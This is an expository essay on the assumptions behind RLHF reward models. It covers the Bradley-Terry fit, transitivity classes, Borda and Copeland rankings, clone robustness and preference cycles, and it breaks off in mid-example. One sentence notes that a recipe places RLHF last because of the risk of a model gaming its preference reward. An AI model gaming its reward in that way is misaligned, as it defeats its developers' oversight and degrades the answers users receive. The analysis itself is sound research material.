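# How the assumed structure of a reward model shapes the values a language model learns

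## How a reward model is learned from comparisons and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Developers use comparisons because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

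Turning annotators' picks into scores requires an assumption about how the picks arise. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that every response has one score and that the gap between two scores determines the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Alternatives give each pair of responses its own probability, learn the form of the model from the data, or allow different people to have different scores. The choice of assumption matters most when annotators disagree, because it then helps determine whose judgment the trained model follows.

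Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others: automatic checks of mathematics and code, and rubrics, in which a second language model grades a response against explicit criteria. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage Amazon training recipe. They put RLHF last because they see the real risk of a model gaming its reward in preference rewards on open-ended tasks. The RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Human choices also remain in use for frontier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

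### From paired responses to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard pipeline into three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good example answers. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model generates pairs of responses, annotators mark the better one in each pair, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard recipe, with the score read at the last token of the response. In the third phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses.

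For this third phase it helps to see the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The fine-tuned model from which training starts is the reference policy, π₀. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a response drawn from π, r(x, y) is its score, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The weight λ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, and because an unpenalised policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

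The exact solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

The new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/λ), and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two responses, A and B, so the odds of A against B under the new policy are the odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ).

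Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and A scores 0.4 higher. With λ = 1, the trained policy produces A about 1.5 times as often as B. With λ = 0.1 it produces A about 55 times as often. A gap that looks minor in the reward model can thus become a very large gap in behaviour, and Halpern and colleagues make the same warning about errors in how the reward model combines conflicting judgments. (Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect and its possible size.)

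The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If a developer adds 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the policy doesn't change. Scores for responses to different prompts, such as 3 for a poem and 2 for a tax answer, are therefore not comparable under this training objective.

Some developers skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization. Rafailov and colleagues derive this method by solving the formula above for the score, which gives r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, where the extra term cancels, and train the policy directly on the picks. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how picks arise, so criticisms of that assumption apply to it too.

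The "values" a language model learns in this way are the ranking and trade-offs its policy ends up with, meaning which responses it has come to favour relative to the reference policy and how much of one quality it gives up for another, such as candour for tact. The reward model's scores matter only through their effect on this ranking and these trade-offs.

### Four assumptions in one procedure

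Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the win probability, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′ for prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

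−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

with y⁺ the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other. This is ordinary maximum likelihood: the best scores are those under which the observed picks were most probable. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart, and the push is proportional to the probability that the current scores give to the opposite pick. A pick that the scores already predict with confidence hardly moves them.

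Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In a chess tournament, only the players' results need explaining. Annotators' comparisons involve more than that, and a developer who fits a reward model to them this way makes at least four separate assumptions, which are easy to confuse.

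The most basic assumption is that a single score exists. For each prompt, there must be some assignment of numbers r(y) to responses, and some increasing function F, called the link function, such that P(y ≻ y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)). This is a heavy restriction, because n responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair could otherwise have its own win probability. When scores determine all the win probabilities, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) count only n − 1 free numbers in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For ten responses, that means 9 numbers instead of 45.

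The logistic link is a further assumption, usually a much milder one. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the cumulative normal distribution. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the logistic link implies that A beats C with probability 0.778, and the normal link implies 0.782. This difference is too small to detect in most datasets, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

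What the logistic link adds is that odds multiply. A win probability of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1, 0.7 is odds of 2.33 to 1, and the product, 3.5 to 1, is 0.778. The statistician I. J. Good derived the whole Bradley-Terry model from this rule in 1955. In an equivalent form it gives a direct check on any three responses, with no fitting at all:

P(A ≻ B) · P(B ≻ C) · P(C ≻ A) = P(A ≻ C) · P(C ≻ B) · P(B ≻ A)

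The two ways of going round in a circle must be equally likely.

The reward class is the set of scoring functions that the reward model can represent. In practice, a reward model uses one set of parameters to score every response instead of fitting a separate score for each. This lets it score responses that no annotator has seen, but it also ties the scores together. Halpern and colleagues review the simplest case, in which the score is a linear function of fixed features of the response. For a broad family of losses, including the logistic loss, there are features and annotator populations for which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted scores rank them in the opposite order. This can happen because the parameters are fitted to all comparisons at once, and the two responses may differ along a direction in feature space that has little effect on the total loss. If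 each response could be scored independently, the same losses would respect unanimous preferences, so the failure is evidence against the reward class and not against giving each response a single score.

Last, the procedure treats annotators as interchangeable, because the loss has no term for who made a pick. A win probability of 0.6 can mean that each annotator would choose A six times in ten, or that 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% never do. The fitted scores are the same either way. The annotator's identity is part of the hidden context, which is everything that affects a pick but isn't given to the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, conflicting picks are usually interpreted under this assumption as noisy observations of one common truth.

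The Bradley-Terry model can fit exactly even when disagreement between annotators is not noise. Suppose each annotator has a private score for each response, made up of a common score plus a personal deviation, and always picks the response with the higher private score. If the deviations are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the population's win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Fang and colleagues include this standard derivation in their survey. All the disagreement in this population comes from real differences in preference, so a good fit is poor evidence that disagreement is noise.

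### Three responses and two groups

A small example keeps these assumptions apart. Take one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. Of the annotators, 60% rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always picks by that ranking. The win probabilities follow by counting:

- A over B: 0.6
- A over C: 0.6
- B over C: 1.0

All the disagreement here lies between the groups. Everyone agrees that B is better than C, and the groups differ over where A belongs.

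Good's rule fails here because the product is 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.24 one way round the circle and 0.6 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 the other way. This means no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these three numbers. A weaker assumption might fit them, depending on how much structure it gives up.

### From Bradley-Terry to no restriction

Statisticians and psychologists have developed a range of such assumptions. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) arranges them as classes of win probabilities, each contained in the next. For any three responses where A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the classes differ in what they require of how often A beats C. The last column of the table uses the earlier probabilities, 0.6 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C.

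| Class | Requirement | A over C in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | odds(A ≻ C) = odds(A ≻ B) × odds(B ≻ C) | exactly 0.778 |
| One score, any increasing link | P(A ≻ C) = F(r(A) − r(C)), and likewise for the other pairs | above 0.7; the exact value depends on F |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(A ≻ C) ≥ the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) | at least 0.7 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | P(A ≻ C) ≥ the smaller of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) | at least 0.6 |
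| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(A ≻ C) ≥ 1/2 | at least 0.5 |
| No restriction | P(A ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) = 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

Definitions vary slightly between authors. Some define strong transitivity as the existence of a single ranking in which a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against any third response; *To stay discovered* (2018) contains a proof that the two versions are equivalent. Definitions of moderate transitivity differ in substance, however. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires P(A ≻ C) to be strictly greater than the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal.

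Every single-score model satisfies strong transitivity. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. When A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, neither of these gaps is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. Because the link function is increasing, the probability that A is preferred to C is also at least as large as the probability that A is preferred to B or that B is preferred to C.

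The converse fails. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample with four cars. Their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. If one car is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they decide by comfort, with some randomness. Buyers choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time.

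No single score per car produces this pattern under any link, even though the probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. Since 6/8 exceeds 5/8, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4, but the probabilities for those pairs are in the opposite order. The buyers are ordinary people who care about two things and attend to one of them only when the difference is big. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for any number of items from four up, some strongly transitive probabilities stay at least a fixed average distance from every single-score model.

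In the example with two groups of annotators, strong transitivity fails. It would require A to beat C with a probability of at least 1.0, the larger of 0.6 and 1.0, but A beats C with a probability of only 0.6. No single score therefore fits, whatever the link function, so replacing the logistic function with another one would not help. Moderate transitivity holds, but only with equality, so the example fails the stricter definition. Weak transitivity holds because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no preference cycle in which C beats A.

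### What the fit recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a condition on the data under which the Bradley-Terry form is exact. The form is exact when how often y beats y′, divided by how often y′ beats y, equals h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The score is then the logarithm of h.

The Bradley-Terry model is exact whenever, for a given prompt x, the preferred and rejected responses in each record are drawn independently, the preferred one from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one from a distribution p₋. The score of a response y is then log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)). Conversely, any set of win probabilities that fits the Bradley-Terry model could have come from data of this kind. A developer who takes "good" responses from a strong model and "bad" ones from a weak model meets this condition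 by construction. A developer who instead makes each good response by editing a bad one probably violates it, because the preferred response then depends on the rejected one.

A reward model can fit comparisons exactly even if no annotator judged the responses, so an exact fit doesn't show that the score reflects human judgment. For example, when the comparisons pair responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, the score measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a given response than the weak model is.

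When the form is wrong, fitting still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues show what they are. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the expected logistic loss equals

Σ w(y, y′) · KL(P(y ≻ y′) ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))

where the sum runs over pairs (and over prompts) and the weight w(y, y′) is the share of comparisons in the data that involve that pair. KL is here the divergence between two coin flips, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), with p the true win probability and q the fitted one. With unlimited data, then, fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. If annotators compare every pair equally often and the scores are free, this closest model ranks responses by their Borda score, the average win probability against the others.

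When the Bradley-Terry form is exact and the reward class can express it, every term can be zero at once and the weights don't affect the fit. When the form is wrong, the fit has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the weights determine how much each pair's error counts. In the two-group example, data made up mostly of A-against-B comparisons would keep the fitted probability for that pair near 0.6 and shift the error onto the other two pairs. A different mix of pairs therefore gives different scores, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

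The divergence also penalizes errors of the same size differently. Fitting 0.7 where the truth is 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.023, while fitting 0.9 where the truth is 1.0 gives 0.105, more than four times as much, so near-unanimous pairs influence the scores more than contested ones. The scores stay finite even though B always beats C. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores, which is that however the responses are split into two sets, some response in the second must have beaten one in the first at least once. This example meets the condition because C sometimes beats A, A sometimes beats B, and B beats C.

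Which Bradley-Terry model is "closest" also depends on how distance is measured. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a different definition, least squares on the log-odds with every pair weighted equally. The two definitions agree when the Bradley-Terry form is exact but can differ otherwise. The least-squares version also needs a cut-off for unanimous pairs such as B and C, whose log-odds are infinite.

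A reward model is misspecified when no member of its assumed family matches the process that produced the data, which leaves a gap between the true win probabilities and even the closest model in the family. Estimation error, by contrast, comes from having finite data and shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. Pukdee and colleagues separated the two in a simulation. They fitted reward models to between 128 and 131,072 synthetic comparisons, first from a true Bradley-Terry source and then from one altered so that it no longer followed the Bradley-Terry form but had the same closest Bradley-Terry model.

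In both cases the learned scores approached the same target as the sample grew, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to 0.10 or less. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 under the true Bradley-Terry source, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 under the altered source. The latter was levelling off but still declining slightly at the largest sample, so the permanent part is probably somewhat below 0.066. More data brought the fitted model closer to the best available Bradley-Terry model, but could not remove the error that remains in that model.

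A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Some quantities that people care about are not identified, even with a correct model and plenty of annotators. The main example is how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues show that unless the link function is linear, pooled win probabilities cannot determine which of two responses has the higher average reward across a mixed population.

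Suppose the 60% of annotators who prefer A to B each gain 1 unit from getting A rather than B, on a common scale of benefit. If the other 40% each lose 0.5 units, A is better on average by 0.4. If they each lose 3 units, B is better on average by 0.6. The annotators make the same choices in both cases, so a million more comparisons would still split 60 to 40 and would not show which case is true.

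## The view that one score per response is enough

Someone can defend using a single score without believing that the Bradley-Terry model is true. They can accept that no set of scores reproduces the win probabilities of the two groups in the example, and still hold that a single score makes the best use of the data developers have and is enough for training.

Estimating a separate score for each of N responses from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that developers often have only N/2, because each response appears in a single comparison. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of competing language models. Its 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on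 average, which is plenty for estimating one score per model directly. A reward model needs far fewer comparisons per response because its parameters are shared, so learning from one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that if a true score exists and varies smoothly with the features of the prompt and the response, a neural network fitted with the logistic loss recovers the differences between scores as comparisons accumulate. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower when there are more features.

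Scoring each answer also takes less computation than comparing every pair. A developer can find the best of 64 candidate answers by computing 64 scores, whereas checking every pair takes 2,016 comparisons. With scores, reinforcement learning can reward a single answer without comparing it with another.

### Only the order has to be right

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model does not need to predict win probabilities at all. If a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several candidates, the scores only have to rank the candidates correctly, a requirement they call order consistency. Stretching the scale of the scores would make the predicted probabilities inaccurate but would not change which response is picked.

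Nobody observes the true order of two responses, so Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the truly better one with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the true gap and ξ is an increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The logistic and normal links are special cases. Suppose the model's ordering matches the annotators' picks with probability at least 1 − δε, where ε is below 0.15, and ξ(Δ) is at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a fraction κ of pairs. Then the model's ordering matches the true one with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

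If ε and δ are both 0.05, the model must match 99.75% of the picks, and annotators must be right about 97% of the time on all but the fraction κ of pairs. The guarantee is then 75% minus κ. On a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40, no model can match more than 60% of the picks, so the guarantee is for questions on which people nearly agree. Those are also the questions on which it is easiest to believe in a "true order".

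If only the order of the responses matters, the reward model doesn't have to be trained on pairs. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each response as a winner or a loser, training an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score. They found the method effective in experiments with more than 12,000 runs, six language models and two datasets. An unrestricted classifier would learn how often each response wins against a random opponent. In the running example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%, which gives log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and −1.39. The classifier would therefore rank B first, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

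### Why the Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order because it ranks responses by Borda score when each response's score can vary independently and annotators compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for unlimited data in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The central identity is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo.

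The proof begins with one pair. If the true win probability is p and the score gap is t, the expected logistic loss is

−p log σ(t) − (1 − p) log σ(−t)

and its slope in t is σ(t) − p, the fitted probability minus the true one.

Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and every other response by the same amount. At the minimum of the total loss, the slopes for y must add up to zero, which means

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

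with both sums running over all responses z other than y. The fitted probabilities for y can be wrong pair by pair, but their average is exactly right.

Next, add ½ to both sides, as if y also met itself and tied. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z))

now runs over every response, y included. The right side is ½ plus n − 1 times the Borda score of y. The function f is the same for all responses, and it is strictly increasing. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

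Siththaranjan and colleagues include a small penalty on the squared scores, because without one the minimum may not exist. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f(t), but the function still increases, so the ranking doesn't change.

For the running example, set r(A) = 0. The matching conditions for A and B are

σ(−r(B)) + σ(−r(C)) = 1.2

σ(r(B)) + σ(r(B) − r(C)) = 1.4

and the solution is r(B) ≈ 0.31 and r(C) ≈ −1.24.

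| Pair | True win probability | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit gives B a 0.58 chance of beating A, but the true chance is 0.40. All three errors are the same size, about 0.18. This must happen with three responses, because each response takes part in two comparisons and the fit must match its average win rate, so its two errors cancel.

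A majority prefers A to each of the other responses here, which makes A the Condorcet winner, but the fitted model ranks it second. This could not happen if the Bradley-Terry model described these preferences exactly, because the response with the highest score would then beat every other response more than half the time.

The example also shows a limit of order consistency. The classifier and the Bradley-Terry fit both rank the responses B, A, C, but the gap between B and A is 0.44 under the classifier and 0.31 under the fit. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the classifier's scores lead to a policy that produces B about 83 times as often as A, while the Bradley-Terry scores lead to one that produces B about 21 times as often. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that, in general, two reward functions that agree only on the order of responses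 share their optimal policies when the penalty weight is zero.

### Compromise or blandness

Sixty percent of annotators rank response A first and response B second, while the other 40% rank B first and A last. There is a reasonable case for ranking B first as a compromise.

The Borda score gives a response 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last. B averages 1.4 points and A averages 1.2. If the steps between places are equally large for everybody, B does more good on average. Because the 40% put C between B and A, Borda scoring in effect assumes that they care more about the difference between B and A than the 60% do. C's position may be weak evidence of that, but pairwise picks carry no direct information about how strongly people feel, so any rule based on them requires a guess. B is the better choice if each person in the minority loses more than 1.5 times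 what each person in the majority gains from getting A instead of B. Someone building a single assistant for millions of people could well prefer the answer that no large group puts last.

Critics see the same result as a defect. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of this pattern. Three people out of five like blue best, then red, then green, and the other two prefer red, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a policy trained on these preferences would lean towards red even though most of the group would have chosen blue. The paper presents this as counterintuitive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects the rule to the familiar complaint that language models sound like "the safe average", and suggests that the loss can cause this even without explicit safety tuning. Halpern and colleagues describe the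 classic worry that an answer everybody finds acceptable can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

How serious this is depends on the prompt. An answer that no group ranks last has many advantages for a question about a religious custom, but if the prompt asks for a poem, it may be one that nobody would have wanted. The theorem shows that the loss can favour bland answers, but not how much of the blandness of actual models comes from the loss, which is an empirical question.

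The defence is weaker on the role of C. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and the fit ranks A first. Adding C to the data puts B first, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding copies of a response already in the sample can also change the order. Suppose the sample contains some paraphrases of A, and annotators who compare two versions of A choose each half the time. With one paraphrase, B still leads A, by 0.60 to 0.57 in Borda score. With two, they tie at 0.55. With three, A leads by 0.54 to 0.52, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates, or clones, are especially likely in generated text, because a language model tends to produce many wordings of a few substantive answers.

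In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a formal requirement for reward models. When a developer adds a response that is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same score, and no existing score should change by more than a small amount. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model does not meet this requirement and that a weighted version does.

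The weight of a response is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. The fit weights each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three points on a unit square, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025, while the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average of their win probabilities. If A and its paraphrases together had one third of the weight, and B and C had a third each, B would rank first again however many paraphrases there were.

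To test this, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art had the highest after they added clones. With the weighted fit, adding clones hardly changed the three topics' average scores. The researchers designed the case to show the problem, and they state that it does not indicate how common harmful clones are in real datasets.

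The repair keeps one score per response, so defenders can treat the objection as answered. But it needs a measure of distance between responses, and its guarantee assumes that annotators feel nearly the same about responses that are close together. That doesn't always hold for text. Two answers that differ only in recommending 5 or 50 milligrams of a drug are nearly identical in wording, but annotators may judge them very differently. The repair also does nothing about blandness, since it ranks the compromise first again.

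### Reversing a unanimous preference

When the reward model can give each response any score, the fitted scores never contradict a unanimous preference, provided each annotator's rankings are consistent. If every annotator prefers B to C, then anyone who prefers C to a third response also prefers B to that response. B therefore does at least as well as C against every third response, and it also beats C directly, so it has the higher Borda score.

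A restricted reward class can break this guarantee, as the linear case described earlier showed. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can happen with only two features. Their example uses three responses that lie far apart and a near-copy of each. Two groups of annotators agree on only one pair, a response and its own near-copy, and the fitted reward ranks that pair in the opposite order.

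Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the mechanism in a simpler case with only one annotator. Suppose she values a response at half its first feature plus all of its second. She ranks three responses in the order U at (1, 0), W at (−0.01, 0.01) and V at (0, 0), because they are worth 0.5, 0.005 and 0 to her. A linear score is then fitted to her comparisons, with two weights whose squares sum to one. U differs from the other two almost entirely in the first feature, and the loss falls as U's margins over them grow, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. W then scores about −0.01 and drops below V, which scores 0. Other weights would have reproduced her ranking exactly, but with a smaller margin for U.

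Because the weights are limited, the fit puts weight where it reduces the loss most. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement can restrict the weights in the same way without any explicit limit, because a large margin on a disputed pair produces a high loss whichever response it favors.

Replacing linear scores with a more flexible model does not guarantee that the reversal disappears. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that some set of responses still produces it for polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The sets in their construction grow with the model, with 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur with large reward models.

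The better reply is that the right data can make linear scores respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this, under some further assumptions, for data in which the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally. Even then, the fitted scores can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy also observe that a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous, so the guarantee matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles.

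More flexible features can't remove the conflict between annotators. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) subtract from a reward model's loss the part that would remain even if the model had the exact win probabilities, and divide the rest in two. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as alike, and agreement cost comes from forcing one score onto win probabilities that no score fits. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they also expose more conflicts by separating responses that had looked the same. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot comparisons, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data and an ideal fit, extra features couldn't raise the total, because the score doesn't have to depend on them, so that pattern probably reflects finite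 data or imperfect fitting. The agreement cost would still remain. In the running example, the errors of 0.18 remain even though the features don't restrict the scores.

### Why the method might work anyway

The method can overrule a majority, yet it has produced assistants that people like. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how developers collect labels. Labels are expensive, so a developer usually pays for only one per pair. Suppose exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it won. A response that won them all has the highest possible Borda score and comes first. If the labels contain no cycle, the fitted scores rank all the responses in the order the labels imply.

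The result has demanding conditions: it needs a label for every pair and a score for every response that can be set independently. It also describes only the recorded labels, which are a tiny sample of what the population thinks. In the running example, if a randomly drawn annotator labels each pair, B always beats C. A wins both of its comparisons and comes first with probability 0.36, while B beats A and comes first with probability 0.40. With the remaining probability of 0.24, A beats B but C beats A, and this cycle gives all three responses the same score. A, the majority's favourite, therefore comes first less often than B, the compromise. A reward model that shares parameters across thousands of similar prompts also averages over many such draws, which restores win rates near 0.6 and therefore the Borda ranking.

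Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour largely incidental, a by-product of cost. A simpler explanation, agreement among evaluators, may account for more of it. Halpern and colleagues observe that these methods have done well on tasks where evaluators mostly agree, and in those cases Borda scores and majority votes will usually favour the same answers.

### Taking a majority vote first

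Some developers collect several labels per pair but keep only the majority label. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this and treat the discarded detail as noise. Discarding it changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

After the vote, the win rate of every pair is 1 for the majority's side and 0 for the other. The Borda proof works for any win rates, so it applies to these as well, and a response's average is now the share of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking candidates by the number of such wins is Copeland's rule. In the running example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none. The order changes from B, A, C to A, B, C, with the same annotators and the same loss function. (The fit does need a penalty on large scores here, because A no longer loses to anything and its score would otherwise grow without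 limit.)

Xiao and colleagues prove that when every annotator has a complete ranking and the scores are unconstrained, this version always puts a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimity. But it ignores the size of each majority. A split of 60 to 40 counts the same as 100 to 0, so the 40% of annotators who rank A last don't affect the result.

The guarantees are weaker with linear scores. Ge and colleagues show that fitting to majority labels reproduces the majority ranking if that ranking is consistent and a linear score can express it. They also prove that every linear method that uses only majority verdicts can reverse a unanimous preference. Their alternative considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. It uses Copeland scores to fill the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring response that some linear function could put there, and it can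 be computed by solving a series of small linear programs.

### Rubrics and written judgments

The training objective takes one number per response, so newer graders still have to reduce their judgments to a single score. This applies to rubrics, which split the grade into criteria, and to generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment of a response before giving a verdict. It also applies to graders that compare responses in pairs. If the developer converts their verdicts into each response's share of wins, the result is again a Borda score.

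The usual way to combine criteria is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + …

where each s is a grade on one criterion and each w is its weight. This assumes a fixed rate of exchange, so that a point of candour makes up for the same amount of tact in every answer, however tactless the answer already is. It also assumes that the value of one quality never depends on another, though detail is worth little in an answer that is wrong. A developer can relax both assumptions, for instance by capping the total when a response fails an essential criterion, and will still have one number at the end.

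The weights also settle disagreements between people. Suppose a grader gives A 1 for candour and 0 for tact, B 0.6 for each, and C 0.4 for candour and 0.5 for tact. In the running example, one group of annotators puts 80% of the weight on candour and ranks the responses A, B, C, while the other puts 20% on it and ranks them B, C, A. If a rubric's weights sum to one, B always scores 0.6 and A's score equals the weight on candour, so A comes first if that weight is above 0.6 and B if it is below. Whoever writes the rubric therefore decides which response comes first, which would otherwise depend on the annotators' picks.

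A weighted sum with positive weights does at least guarantee that C never outranks B, because B is better on both criteria. That guarantee can disappear if the developer uses the criteria to label comparisons and then fits a reward model to the labels. Hollender and Kraiczy had this arrangement in mind when they treated principles as voters. Their inspiration was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles to guide comparisons. In their setting, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can still receive the higher score.

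## The view that pairs should be modelled directly, without a score

Some researchers prefer to drop the score and fit a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first response wins. Its prediction for A and C does not have to follow from its predictions for the other two pairs, so it can reproduce any set of win probabilities, including the 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 of the running example. The main argument for this approach is that a group can have preferences that no score can express, even when each member's preferences are consistent.

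### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three groups of equal size rank A, B and C. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each pair then splits the annotators two to one:

- A over B: 2/3
- B over C: 2/3
- C over A: 2/3

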